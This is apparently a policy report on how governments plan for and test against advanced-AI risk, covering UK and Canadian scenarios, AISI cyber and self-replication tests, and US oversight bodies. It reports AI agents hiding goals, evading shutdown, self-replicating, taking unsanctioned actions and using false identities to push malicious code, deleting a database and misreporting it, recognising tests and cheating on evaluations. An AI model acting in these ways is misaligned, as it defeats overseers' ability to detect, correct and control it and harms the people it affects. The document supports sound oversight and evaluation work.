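Officials also look ahead to 2040, with much less confidence. They suggest that AI systems could cause severe harm to keep or increase their power, for example by disrupting infrastructure, misusing scientific knowledge or persuading powerful people. In the most extreme case, this could threaten humanity's existence. They add that people who got hold of such systems could do critical harm even if the systems had no hidden goals.

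### Loss of control without a take-off

A government would need a plan for rogue AI even if progress slowed. In the Open Frontier scenario, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems because of faulty goals, sabotage or failures that spread from one agent to another. The rogue systems run vast numbers of copies of themselves, gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages.

Part of this came true 25 days after the office published its scenarios, when the intrusion into Hugging Face began. Unlike the rogue systems in Open Frontier, OpenAI's agents did not spread out of reach. The scenario also attributes such events largely to open-weight models, which are harder to monitor, but these agents belonged to a leading company and ran mostly on a model it had not released. Planners who read Open Frontier as a warning only about freely available models would have overlooked this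 source of risk.

The visible incidents in this scenario are easier to plan for than the hidden ones in Take-Off. An outage has a start time, victims and someone who reports it, and officials can rehearse the response.

Slow progress until 2030 would not rule out a take-off afterwards. In the outlook for Slow Burn, officials warn that a sudden breakthrough could catch institutions unprepared after several quiet years. In Transformation Economy, they say that fully automating AI research could suddenly produce systems that vastly outperform experts. A department that considers Take-Off implausible by 2030 might still need a plan for it a few years later.

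### What emergency planners can and cannot use

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. Officials therefore cannot place Take-Off on the risk matrix of the NSRA, and ministers cannot use it to compare spending on AI with spending on pandemics. The office argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve some kinds of uncertainty. This is reasonable for AI, because expert estimates differ so widely. But without likelihoods, a department can pick whichever scenario suits its existing plans. The office advises policy teams to test each plan against all five scenarios, which would prevent this if they followed the advice.

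The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new. This makes them less useful for planning a response than for testing policies, where a team can add a measure and ask what would change. In Take-Off, no minister orders an investigation, no regulator cuts off access and no one attempts a shutdown, so the scenario does not show which of these steps would work, who could take them or how long they would take. The assumption probably also makes the future look worse than it would be, since real governments react to bad news. When the office published its first set of scenarios, it said that the British government doing nothing before 2030 was implausible.

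The printed edition carries a notice that its contents are not government policy. Its publication does not require any department to prepare for Take-Off, nor does it show that ministers find that scenario realistic. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, hopes that departments will use the scenarios as a shared baseline. That would at least stop the health and finance ministries from planning for different futures, but it would not make anyone responsible for handling an emergency.

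The scenarios with high adoption and job losses also assume, less prominently, that Britain keeps its access to foreign AI models. None of the five scenarios shows what would happen if that access suddenly stopped after hospitals and banks had come to depend on it. Officials recommend testing plans against shocks, including the possible end of trends that everyone expects to continue. A sudden loss of access would be an obvious shock to add.

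The scenarios are deliberately broad, and the office encourages departments to write more specific versions. The Department of Health and Social Care treated advanced AI as a given and adapted the three scenarios with the most capable systems, including Take-Off. It examined the effects on patients, staff, and the health and care systems, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI companies to check whether its versions were credible. But it redefined the security question as whether governance can manage risk without making Britain less competitive. In the published summary, at least, this question replaces the central problem of Take-Off, an AI system that deceives its operators.

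A planning team could turn Take-Off into an emergency exercise by choosing a single moment from it. In an invented example, a newspaper prints the leaked memo in March 2030. The AI system described in the memo schedules operations in British hospitals and handles payments for several banks, and the American partnership running the system insists it has fixed the fault. Officials would have to work out who in Britain could examine the system, who could order hospitals to disconnect it, and how long the hospitals could manage without it. They could do this without agreeing on how likely Take-Off is.

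### What changed after 2023

The Government Office for Science was more guarded about the worst outcomes in 2023. Its *Future risks of frontier AI*, an annex to the government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from frontier AI, but said many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. To pose one, AI systems would have to outpace the measures against them, gain control over critical systems and be able to avoid being shut down.

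The annex drew on more than 50 experts, whose estimates for the arrival of AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. It noted that many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it. It also warned against focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones. It described several routes to catastrophe. People could lose control to an AI system with harmful goals, a single company's model could become the basis for many key systems and then fail, or people could become irreversibly dependent on AI that they did not understand.

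The 2026 edition is blunter. One of its key findings is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention", with no mention of experts who doubt this. In Take-Off, safety measures have fallen behind and the AI system already controls critical systems. Nobody tries to shut it down, because it hides its goals. Most of the annex's conditions for an existential threat are therefore in place. The Government Office for Science considers such a world plausible enough for the whole of government to test its policies against. It gives no likelihoods, however, so this does not show that it now considers a catastrophe likely.

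Take-Off developed mainly from a 2023 scenario, "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", in which a technology company launches a system it describes as AGI.

| | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge (2023) | Take-Off (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the leading system | A large technology company | A partnership of the US government and leading companies |
| Does it have harmful goals? | Evaluators cannot tell | Yes, and it hides them |
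| Self-improvement | Possibly rapid, but safeguards have held so far | Drives the acceleration |
| Jobs | Limited net losses, and shorter working weeks at some firms | Unemployment above recession levels |
| Relations between states | Slow progress on cooperation | An arms race |
| Safety or security score | 4 | 1 |
| Global cooperation score | 2 | 1 |

The older scenario is less alarming than Take-Off, but its uncertainty is closer to what ministers would face. Evaluators suspect that the AI system behaves well only because it recognises a test, and they have no way to find out. Readers of Take-Off know from the start that the system is deceptive, but a real government would have to act without knowing.

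The 2023 scenarios also ended with policy implications, whereas the 2026 scenarios end with an outlook to 2040. For the Knife Edge scenario, officials advised that developers should design ways to recall and contain AI models well before such measures were needed, because a model becomes harder to withdraw once the economy depends on it. They also reported that some experts found the scenario implausible by 2030, while others thought it plausible enough to plan for.

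The 2026 update no longer includes a take-off started by open-source developers. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", the other 2023 scenario with the highest score for AI capability, open-source developers make the breakthrough by combining several narrow AI systems into highly autonomous agents. The large companies need weeks to catch up, and by then careless and malicious users have done serious damage. The Government Office for Science also gave this scenario the highest score for access. In 2026, officials merged it into Take-Off, where the leading developers no longer release open-weight models. A government that based its plans on the new scenarios might assume that it could stop a runaway system by contacting a few American companies.

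Expectations of AI rose across the scenarios. In 2023, the slowest scenario was "AI Disappoints", where most systems still needed close human supervision in 2030. In its successor, "Slow Burn", AI outperforms experts in cybersecurity and writes nearly all code. The supposed AGI in the 2023 scenarios could work on the same task for days or weeks. By 2026, officials expected continued progress to bring AI that completes projects worth a month or more of human work. These measures differ, but the comparison suggests that capabilities that looked extreme in 2023 were close to the middle of the range less than three years later.

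In 2026, officials also added a largely favourable scenario, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture. They had left out any such future in 2023 because most of the experts they consulted thought that a good outcome would require government action.

The first set of scenarios is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. By then, the year of the "key turning points in 2025" that led to each scenario had already begun.

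### Canada's workshop and other official scenarios

The Canadian Privy Council Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) warned that unexpected leaps in AI capability could lead to "moments of strategic surprise". Intelligence assessment staff at the office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, completed the inventory in May of that year, before the Bletchley summit. The office restricted it to official use, but it is now available on the website of Canada's public inquiry into foreign interference.

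The Privy Council Office also co-hosted a workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Participants met in Ottawa for a full day to explore what the next generation of AI systems could mean for national security, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *AI National Security Scenarios Workshop*. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises the results. The AI Safety Gov Tracker's *AI and National Security* lists five scenarios up to 2030, as in the British exercise, along with policy recommendations. The recommendations are meant to prompt debate among policymakers and the public, so they do not commit the Canadian government to anything.

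The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network on security and defence, describes an exercise that took government officials through risks including loss of control and catastrophic misuse. According to the network, the conclusion was that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman AI within five years. This goes further than the British scenarios, which set no deadline for preparation. A government can decide to prepare now without believing that such systems will probably arrive within five years.

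Policy Horizons Canada, which does foresight work for the federal government, published *Foresight on AI* in February 2026. The report contains four scenarios covering possible future AI capabilities and longer-term risks. The organisation offers them as a way to question policy assumptions and, like its British counterpart, says that they are not predictions.

Neither Canada nor Britain is likely to build the first AGI. The Government Office for Science cites an assessment that only American or Chinese developers have the money, talent and infrastructure to do it within five years. The Network for Strategic Analysis argues that Canada should plan for AGI because it is unlikely to build it first, while some Canadians conclude from the same fact that it has no need to. The Take-Off scenario supports the network's view. In it, Britain does not own the leading AI system and gets access to it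 late, but its workers still lose their jobs, and the country would still be exposed if the system turned against the people who run it.

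## How would a government know that dangerous AI capabilities had arrived?

The British government tests frontier AI through the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US government does so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both depend on developers for access to unreleased models, so the companies whose systems might be dangerous can decide how early a government finds out.

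### From access to a warning

For a warning to reach someone who can act on it, testers have to get access to a model, run a test and obtain a result. Someone then has to judge what the result means for public safety and report it to that person.

In both countries, government testers can examine an unreleased model only if its developer consents. AISI describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, as a voluntary collaboration. NIST's web page about the American centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also refers to voluntary agreements. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, gives the European Commission a legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. Testers can examine an open-weight model without permission, but only once it is available for anyone to download.

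The test also depends on the developer's consent. Released models usually have filters that block dangerous requests, so testers need a version without them to find out what the model itself can do. Developers frequently supply such versions to the American centre, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

The testers have the most control over the result, but they have few agreed standards for testing. Consistent practices for valid and repeatable AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST also warns that a test may not measure what people claim it does. For example, a model that answers maths problems accurately may not be good at mathematical reasoning in general.

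Developers often judge the risks of their own models. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had set that threshold, investigated the model and decided which safeguards it needed. A government needs its own evidence to dispute such a judgement.

Evidence of a dangerous capability then has to reach someone in government. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute's findings inform policy and feed into its daily contact with AI companies, national security partners and other countries. In the United States, the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives feedback on evaluations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that US agencies ask developers to volunteer details of incidents the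 developers discover themselves, alongside existing legal duties to report cybersecurity incidents.

These channels suit routine findings. For an alarm, officials also need to agree beforehand which result would lead to which decision. Otherwise, whoever receives the message has to start debating what to do in the middle of a crisis.

### The two testing bodies

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Within its first few months, AISI began testing models before their release. In its first year, it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best available. It argued that a state body has unique expertise in judging risks to national security. By May 2024, it had more than 30 technical researchers, and it has since added partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.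 The Alignment Project, a research fund it runs with outside partners, had £27 million by February 2026.

The American centre has changed more than its British counterpart. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which agreed with the British centre in April 2024 to test models jointly. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre was still called CAISI in July 2026, but by mid-October it was publishing as CAISSI.

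CAISI's remit combines testing with industrial policy. NIST says the centre leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre also compares American and foreign systems, looks for hidden malicious behaviour in the foreign ones, and opposes regulation abroad that the US government considers burdensome. NIST's examples of risk do not include loss of control, although the centre now asks developers to report such incidents. AISI, by contrast, lists loss of control among the problems its research is meant to solve.

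In May 2026 the American centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it then had access to models from five developers before release, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Meta was not among the five. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, so the public record may include only part of what the government learns.

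NIST's web page about CAISI gives no staff numbers or budget. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the 2025 changes to the centre but said lawmakers still had to ensure that it had enough resources and authority. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, says in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth the work requires, and proposes a new national laboratory.

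Other countries also have institutes. AISI (2026) lists ten members of an international network for measuring advanced AI: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Together they mainly develop methods and run shared exercises. In 2025, for example, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Most members have no leading frontier developer at home, so an institute in Kenya or Australia that wanted to test an unreleased American model would have to persuade a foreign company to give it access or rely on what the British and American governments chose to share.

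### The British results on cyberattacks

AISI tracks the length of cyber task that AI systems can complete on their own. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), testers gave models self-contained problems that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. They measured each problem's length by the time a human expert needs to solve it, timing experts on more than a third of the problems and using expert estimates for the rest. They calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

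In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not yet know whether they mark a faster trend or a single jump.

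The test is also running out of difficult tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and also on the sixth once testers lifted a limit on how much text it could process. That limit keeps results comparable over time but makes them understate what models can do. A government that set its warning threshold at a horizon of, say, 40 hours could not use this test to tell when a model had reached it.

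AISI also uses longer exercises in which an AI agent attacks a simulated company network. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later finished the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts as well.

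A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first exercise in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A warning system that tests each model only once would have missed this improvement. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the results do not show that it could break into a well-protected bank.

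AISI also found in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. After a closed model first shows a dangerous cyber skill, a government may therefore have less than half a year before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

### Self-replication and the July 2026 runs

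Self-replication means an AI system copies itself to other computers without human help. If a system can do this, switching off one set of machines may not end an incident. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests to detect early signs of this ability.

For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI also tested models on simplified self-replication tasks and on skills a system would need before it could replicate. On general software tasks that take a person an hour, the best models succeeded more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. A model that passes a simplified replication test has some of the necessary skills, but it might still fail to pay for computers, stay hidden or survive a determined search.

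The strongest evidence about uncontrolled behaviour came from a test that went wrong in July 2026, when AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

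| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures give a rate of about one run in five for Mythos 5, but they are not a reliable guide to the rate elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused material it had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents sometimes took such actions even when they had everything they needed to solve the task legitimately.

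Even though AISI is a specialist government tester and was running the agents on its own computers, it took three days to notice the behaviour. It then contained the incident within about an hour. By comparison, OpenAI took nine days to notice the Hugging Face intrusion. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alert, because nobody had set up monitoring to watch the agents as they worked. AISI says that allowing internet access had been acceptable for older models, and that it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough.

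AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding live monitoring. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### What the American centre has published

The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. The two governments jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and AISI published the results in November and December 2024.

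Some of the more recent public assessments are of Chinese models. In July 2026 the centre and AISI published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, which they found less capable at cyberattacks than the leading closed American models. The centre has also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. These assessments help American officials judge how far Chinese models trail American ones, which matters for export policy and defence. They are less useful for warning that a dangerous capability has appeared for the first time, because a stronger American model probably had it months earlier.

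That is consistent with the centre's priorities before it was last renamed. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed them as the spread of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries.

### Is anyone measuring how far AI speeds up AI research?

Neither institute has published a measurement of how much AI is speeding up research inside the leading companies. AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 contains none, and NIST does not mention one in its description of CAISI's work. Classified measurements may exist, but as far as the public record shows, governments depend on the developers' own figures for the best sign that a take-off had started.

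AISI tests part of the problem by using simplified AI research tasks to check whether a model has skills that could greatly speed up AI development. In 2024 it also funded the research organisation Epoch AI to ask AI researchers how their work might be automated and how to test for it.

A high score on such tasks does not show that research has become faster. Suppose AI makes a share *f* of research work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Research overall then speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

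In an invented example, a government laboratory finds that AI does certain research tasks 10 times faster than people, so *s* is 10. If those tasks make up half of a company's research work (*f* = 0.5), its research runs about 1.8 times as fast as before. If they make up 90% (*f* = 0.9), it runs about 5.3 times as fast. The test result is the same in both cases, but only the second might justify an urgent meeting of ministers. A government laboratory can estimate *s* with its own tests, but it can't estimate *f* without knowing how the company's researchers spend their time, how long they wait for computing power and which tasks they have handed to AI.

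Governments could ask for those records or run controlled studies with a company's staff. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI, and invited comments until February 2027. A typical uplift study compares people with and without AI help. If a company agreed to take part, a study of its AI researchers would provide better evidence than the company's own productivity estimate.

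### A proposal for warning levels

During the Cold War, US intelligence analysts used a method called "indications and warning" to spot preparations for an attack. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt it to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They define an indicator as a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication as documented evidence that it has occurred. They propose seven indicators:

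- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to comply
- **Manipulation:** finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight
- **Deception:** creating false beliefs in people
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, tools or other resources beyond what its operator allowed
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a wrong goal that looked right during training
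- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour after deployment, with recursive self-improvement as a possible later stage

The evidence for these indicators determines a warning level, much as governments set a terrorism threat level.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
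| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale |

According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, all seven indicators have already appeared in some form. In 2025, for example, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. Because this happened in real use, the situation already seemed to fit at least level 2 when they published the proposal in February 2026, though they take no position on the current level.

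The proposal would give officials and engineers a common language, which could prevent much confusion. But the levels rely heavily on a distinction between testing and real use that the events of July 2026 have blurred. AISI's runs took place in a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1. In one run, however, an agent deceived people, tried to manipulate them and covered up its actions, as level 4 requires. The incidents caused no measurable harm and were not widespread, so level 4 does not fit either, and two careful analysts could assign very different levels to the same event.

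The scale also does not define terms such as "isolated" and "widespread" numerically, or say what anyone should do at each level. Without agreed actions, a move from level 2 to level 3 might lead to little more than a press release. Better monitoring could also raise the level by uncovering more incidents, even if AI systems had become no more dangerous.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research looked for hidden misbehaviour in several models. The models' written reasoning often showed that they had detected the evaluation, and they took fewer covert actions when they had detected it than when they had not.

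Hiding a test from an AI agent is hard. AISI placed an agent inside a closed environment on its research platform and tried to conceal where it was, but the agent still worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of a human operator.

A clean test result can be misleading if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it does not recognise a test, never misbehaves when it does, and recognises 99 tests out of 100. It will misbehave in about 0.2% of test runs, so testers have about an 82% chance (0.998^100) of seeing nothing wrong in 100 runs. Repeating the test raises the chance of catching misbehaviour only slowly, so testers would do better to make the test harder to recognise.

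In a test of skill, a model that completes a 32-step attack without cheating has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. A model that fails may lack the skill, or it may be underperforming on purpose. A model that cheats can score well without having the skill, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Testers therefore have to check what the model did as well as its score.

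An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and says that readers should consider the evidence that the model recognises when it is being evaluated.

The warning levels have the same problem. Scheming is the first indicator on the list, but analysts can record it only when the system fails to hide it. A system as deceptive as the one in the Take-Off scenario could keep the official level low until it was too late. A low level is therefore reassuring only if analysts have good reason to think they would have noticed a problem.

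### Results that arrive after deployment

Some evidence will come too late, however good the tests are. Users may not discover what a model can do until after its release, and developers can improve a model that the institutes have already tested. Testing before release does not prevent accidents inside a company, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that by level 4 the systems may already be in widespread use, and that at the highest levels there may be too little time between detection and disaster to contain them. An official who waited for level 4 before writing a shutdown plan would probably have no chance to use it, so governments would have to prepare at level 1 or 2, while the evidence is still weak.

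They recommend continuously monitoring how AI systems behave after deployment. This could catch a model whose behaviour changes gradually or one that behaves well only during tests. Developers, cloud companies and large users hold most of the data this requires, so a government would again need their consent or a legal power to demand it. Monitoring may also miss rare behaviour among millions of ordinary tasks, or produce so many false alarms that analysts stop taking them seriously.

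## Who is in charge of advanced AI risk in the United States, Britain and the European Union?

In the United States, Britain and the European Union, separate bodies test frontier AI, coordinate policy and manage emergencies. The bodies that test AI and coordinate policy are fairly easy to identify, but it is much harder to find a public document that names who would take charge if people lost control of an AI system.

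### American policy from 2023 to mid-2026

President Joe Biden gave much of the early work to the Commerce Department. In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, he told the department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training runs and safety tests. These included any model that could evade human control through deception. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Commerce proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never completed them.

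Biden also issued a national security memorandum, NSM-25, in October 2024 (listed as *National Security Memorandum on AI* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies). It made the US AI Safety Institute the main government contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests of models' hacking skills, and the Department of Energy would cover nuclear and radiological risks. Biden also asked the institute to check whether models could act maliciously on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models. That last check would have been a step towards detecting a take-off.

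President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the plan for compulsory reporting. The memorandum stayed in force for another 16 months.

Trump published his own programme, the AI Action Plan, in July 2025. The copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) divides the work on dangerous AI among several agencies:

- CAISI, as the institute was by then called, would evaluate frontier AI for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons.
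- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems.
- NIST would help incident response teams prepare for AI failures.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would add AI to its instructions for handling cyber incidents.

These were recommendations, and the plan put nobody in overall charge of an AI emergency. Safety was also a secondary aim. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sums up the plan as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations" that hold back American AI.

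That fact sheet accompanied an executive order of 2 June 2026. In the order, Trump told agencies to strengthen their cyber defences with AI and to work with industry on secure deployment (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The order also sets up a clearing house for AI cybersecurity and calls for classified benchmarks for AI models, according to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.

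Three days later, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The director of national intelligence, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) and the head of the NSA had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk, and they also had to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. The federal personnel office had to start creating a reserve of outside AI experts. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so the public text may leave out important assignments.

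The new memorandum mostly concerns AI that the military and intelligence agencies use themselves. Trump did not address it to the Commerce Secretary, and he does not mention CAISI in it or repeat the request to check whether models can automate AI development. CAISI continued its voluntary tests under the Action Plan, but its role under the 2024 memorandum had lapsed.

The definition of "AI incident response" is also narrow. It covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, whether caused by an attack or a malfunction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face a month later had not obviously degraded, since they hacked skillfully but attacked the wrong target.

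Trump also wants contracts that prevent any company from disabling an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would protect troops if a supplier tried to withdraw its model in wartime. But if the model became dangerous, its developer might be unable to switch it off quickly, so the military would need its own way to do so.

### The White House Accord

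On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It came after some technology executives had suggested slowing frontier AI development. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of checks:

1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure they do not hack into systems.
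2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process.

The layers resemble the checks on a listed company's accounts, but American law requires those companies to have their accounts audited, and a public watchdog inspects the auditors. The Accord has no such requirement or watchdog. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, while Trump calls it "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest providers of the computing power that AI runs on, were not among the six signatories.

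The companies accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" at some point. Until then, the Accord makes each company responsible for its own models and gives no government body a new duty to check them.

The Accord had no timetable until officials met the signatories on 3 December. The White House then announced dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

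These dates make it easier to check whether a company has done what it promised, but they are little help in judging the quality of an audit. A company could hire an auditor on time but give it too little access to find problems.

On 29 September, Trump also ordered the government to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. Business Standard reports that officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition of the new term. If later rules use the term, that definition could determine which systems they cover.

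### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SIF) on 4 October 2026. It is a task force of senior officials who also have other jobs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
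- Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office, which was already responsible for the reserve of AI experts

The Super Intelligence Force (SIF) reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The SIF therefore has direct access to the people who could settle a dispute between departments. But it can lose influence quickly if the president's attention shifts, and his successor could abolish it without asking Congress.

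Most public information about the charter comes from the Wall Street Journal. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* relays that the SIF will review AI risks and the existing ways of reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, then recommend how to improve the federal response "under existing authorities". A Greek summary of the same reporting, Tothemaonline's *Ο Τραμπ διόρισε τον Τζέι Κλέιτον «τσάρο» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στις ΗΠΑ*, adds that the SIF must avoid overregulation and regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Officials said they would leave most risk management to the industry.

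The SIF has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. But *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that they began when the SIF adopted its charter on 15 October, which would make the report due on 12 February. Either way, unless companies hire their new auditors before the 31 December deadline, the auditors will have had at most about six weeks to work, so the SIF may have to judge the Accord with almost no audit results.

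At its first meeting, on 15 October, the SIF commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, who will examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last probably comes closest to loss of control. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, citing the White House, also describes plans for a system of early warnings from AI companies and a committee to coordinate law enforcement. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

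*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes part of the division of labour. Michael will build the reporting system, and Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the Accord. The leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes.

Their first case involved Anthropic, whose AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026. Clayton says officials immediately told the company to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. The SIF's leaders thus dealt directly with a company over an incident, although the reported charter asks them only for a review and recommendations.

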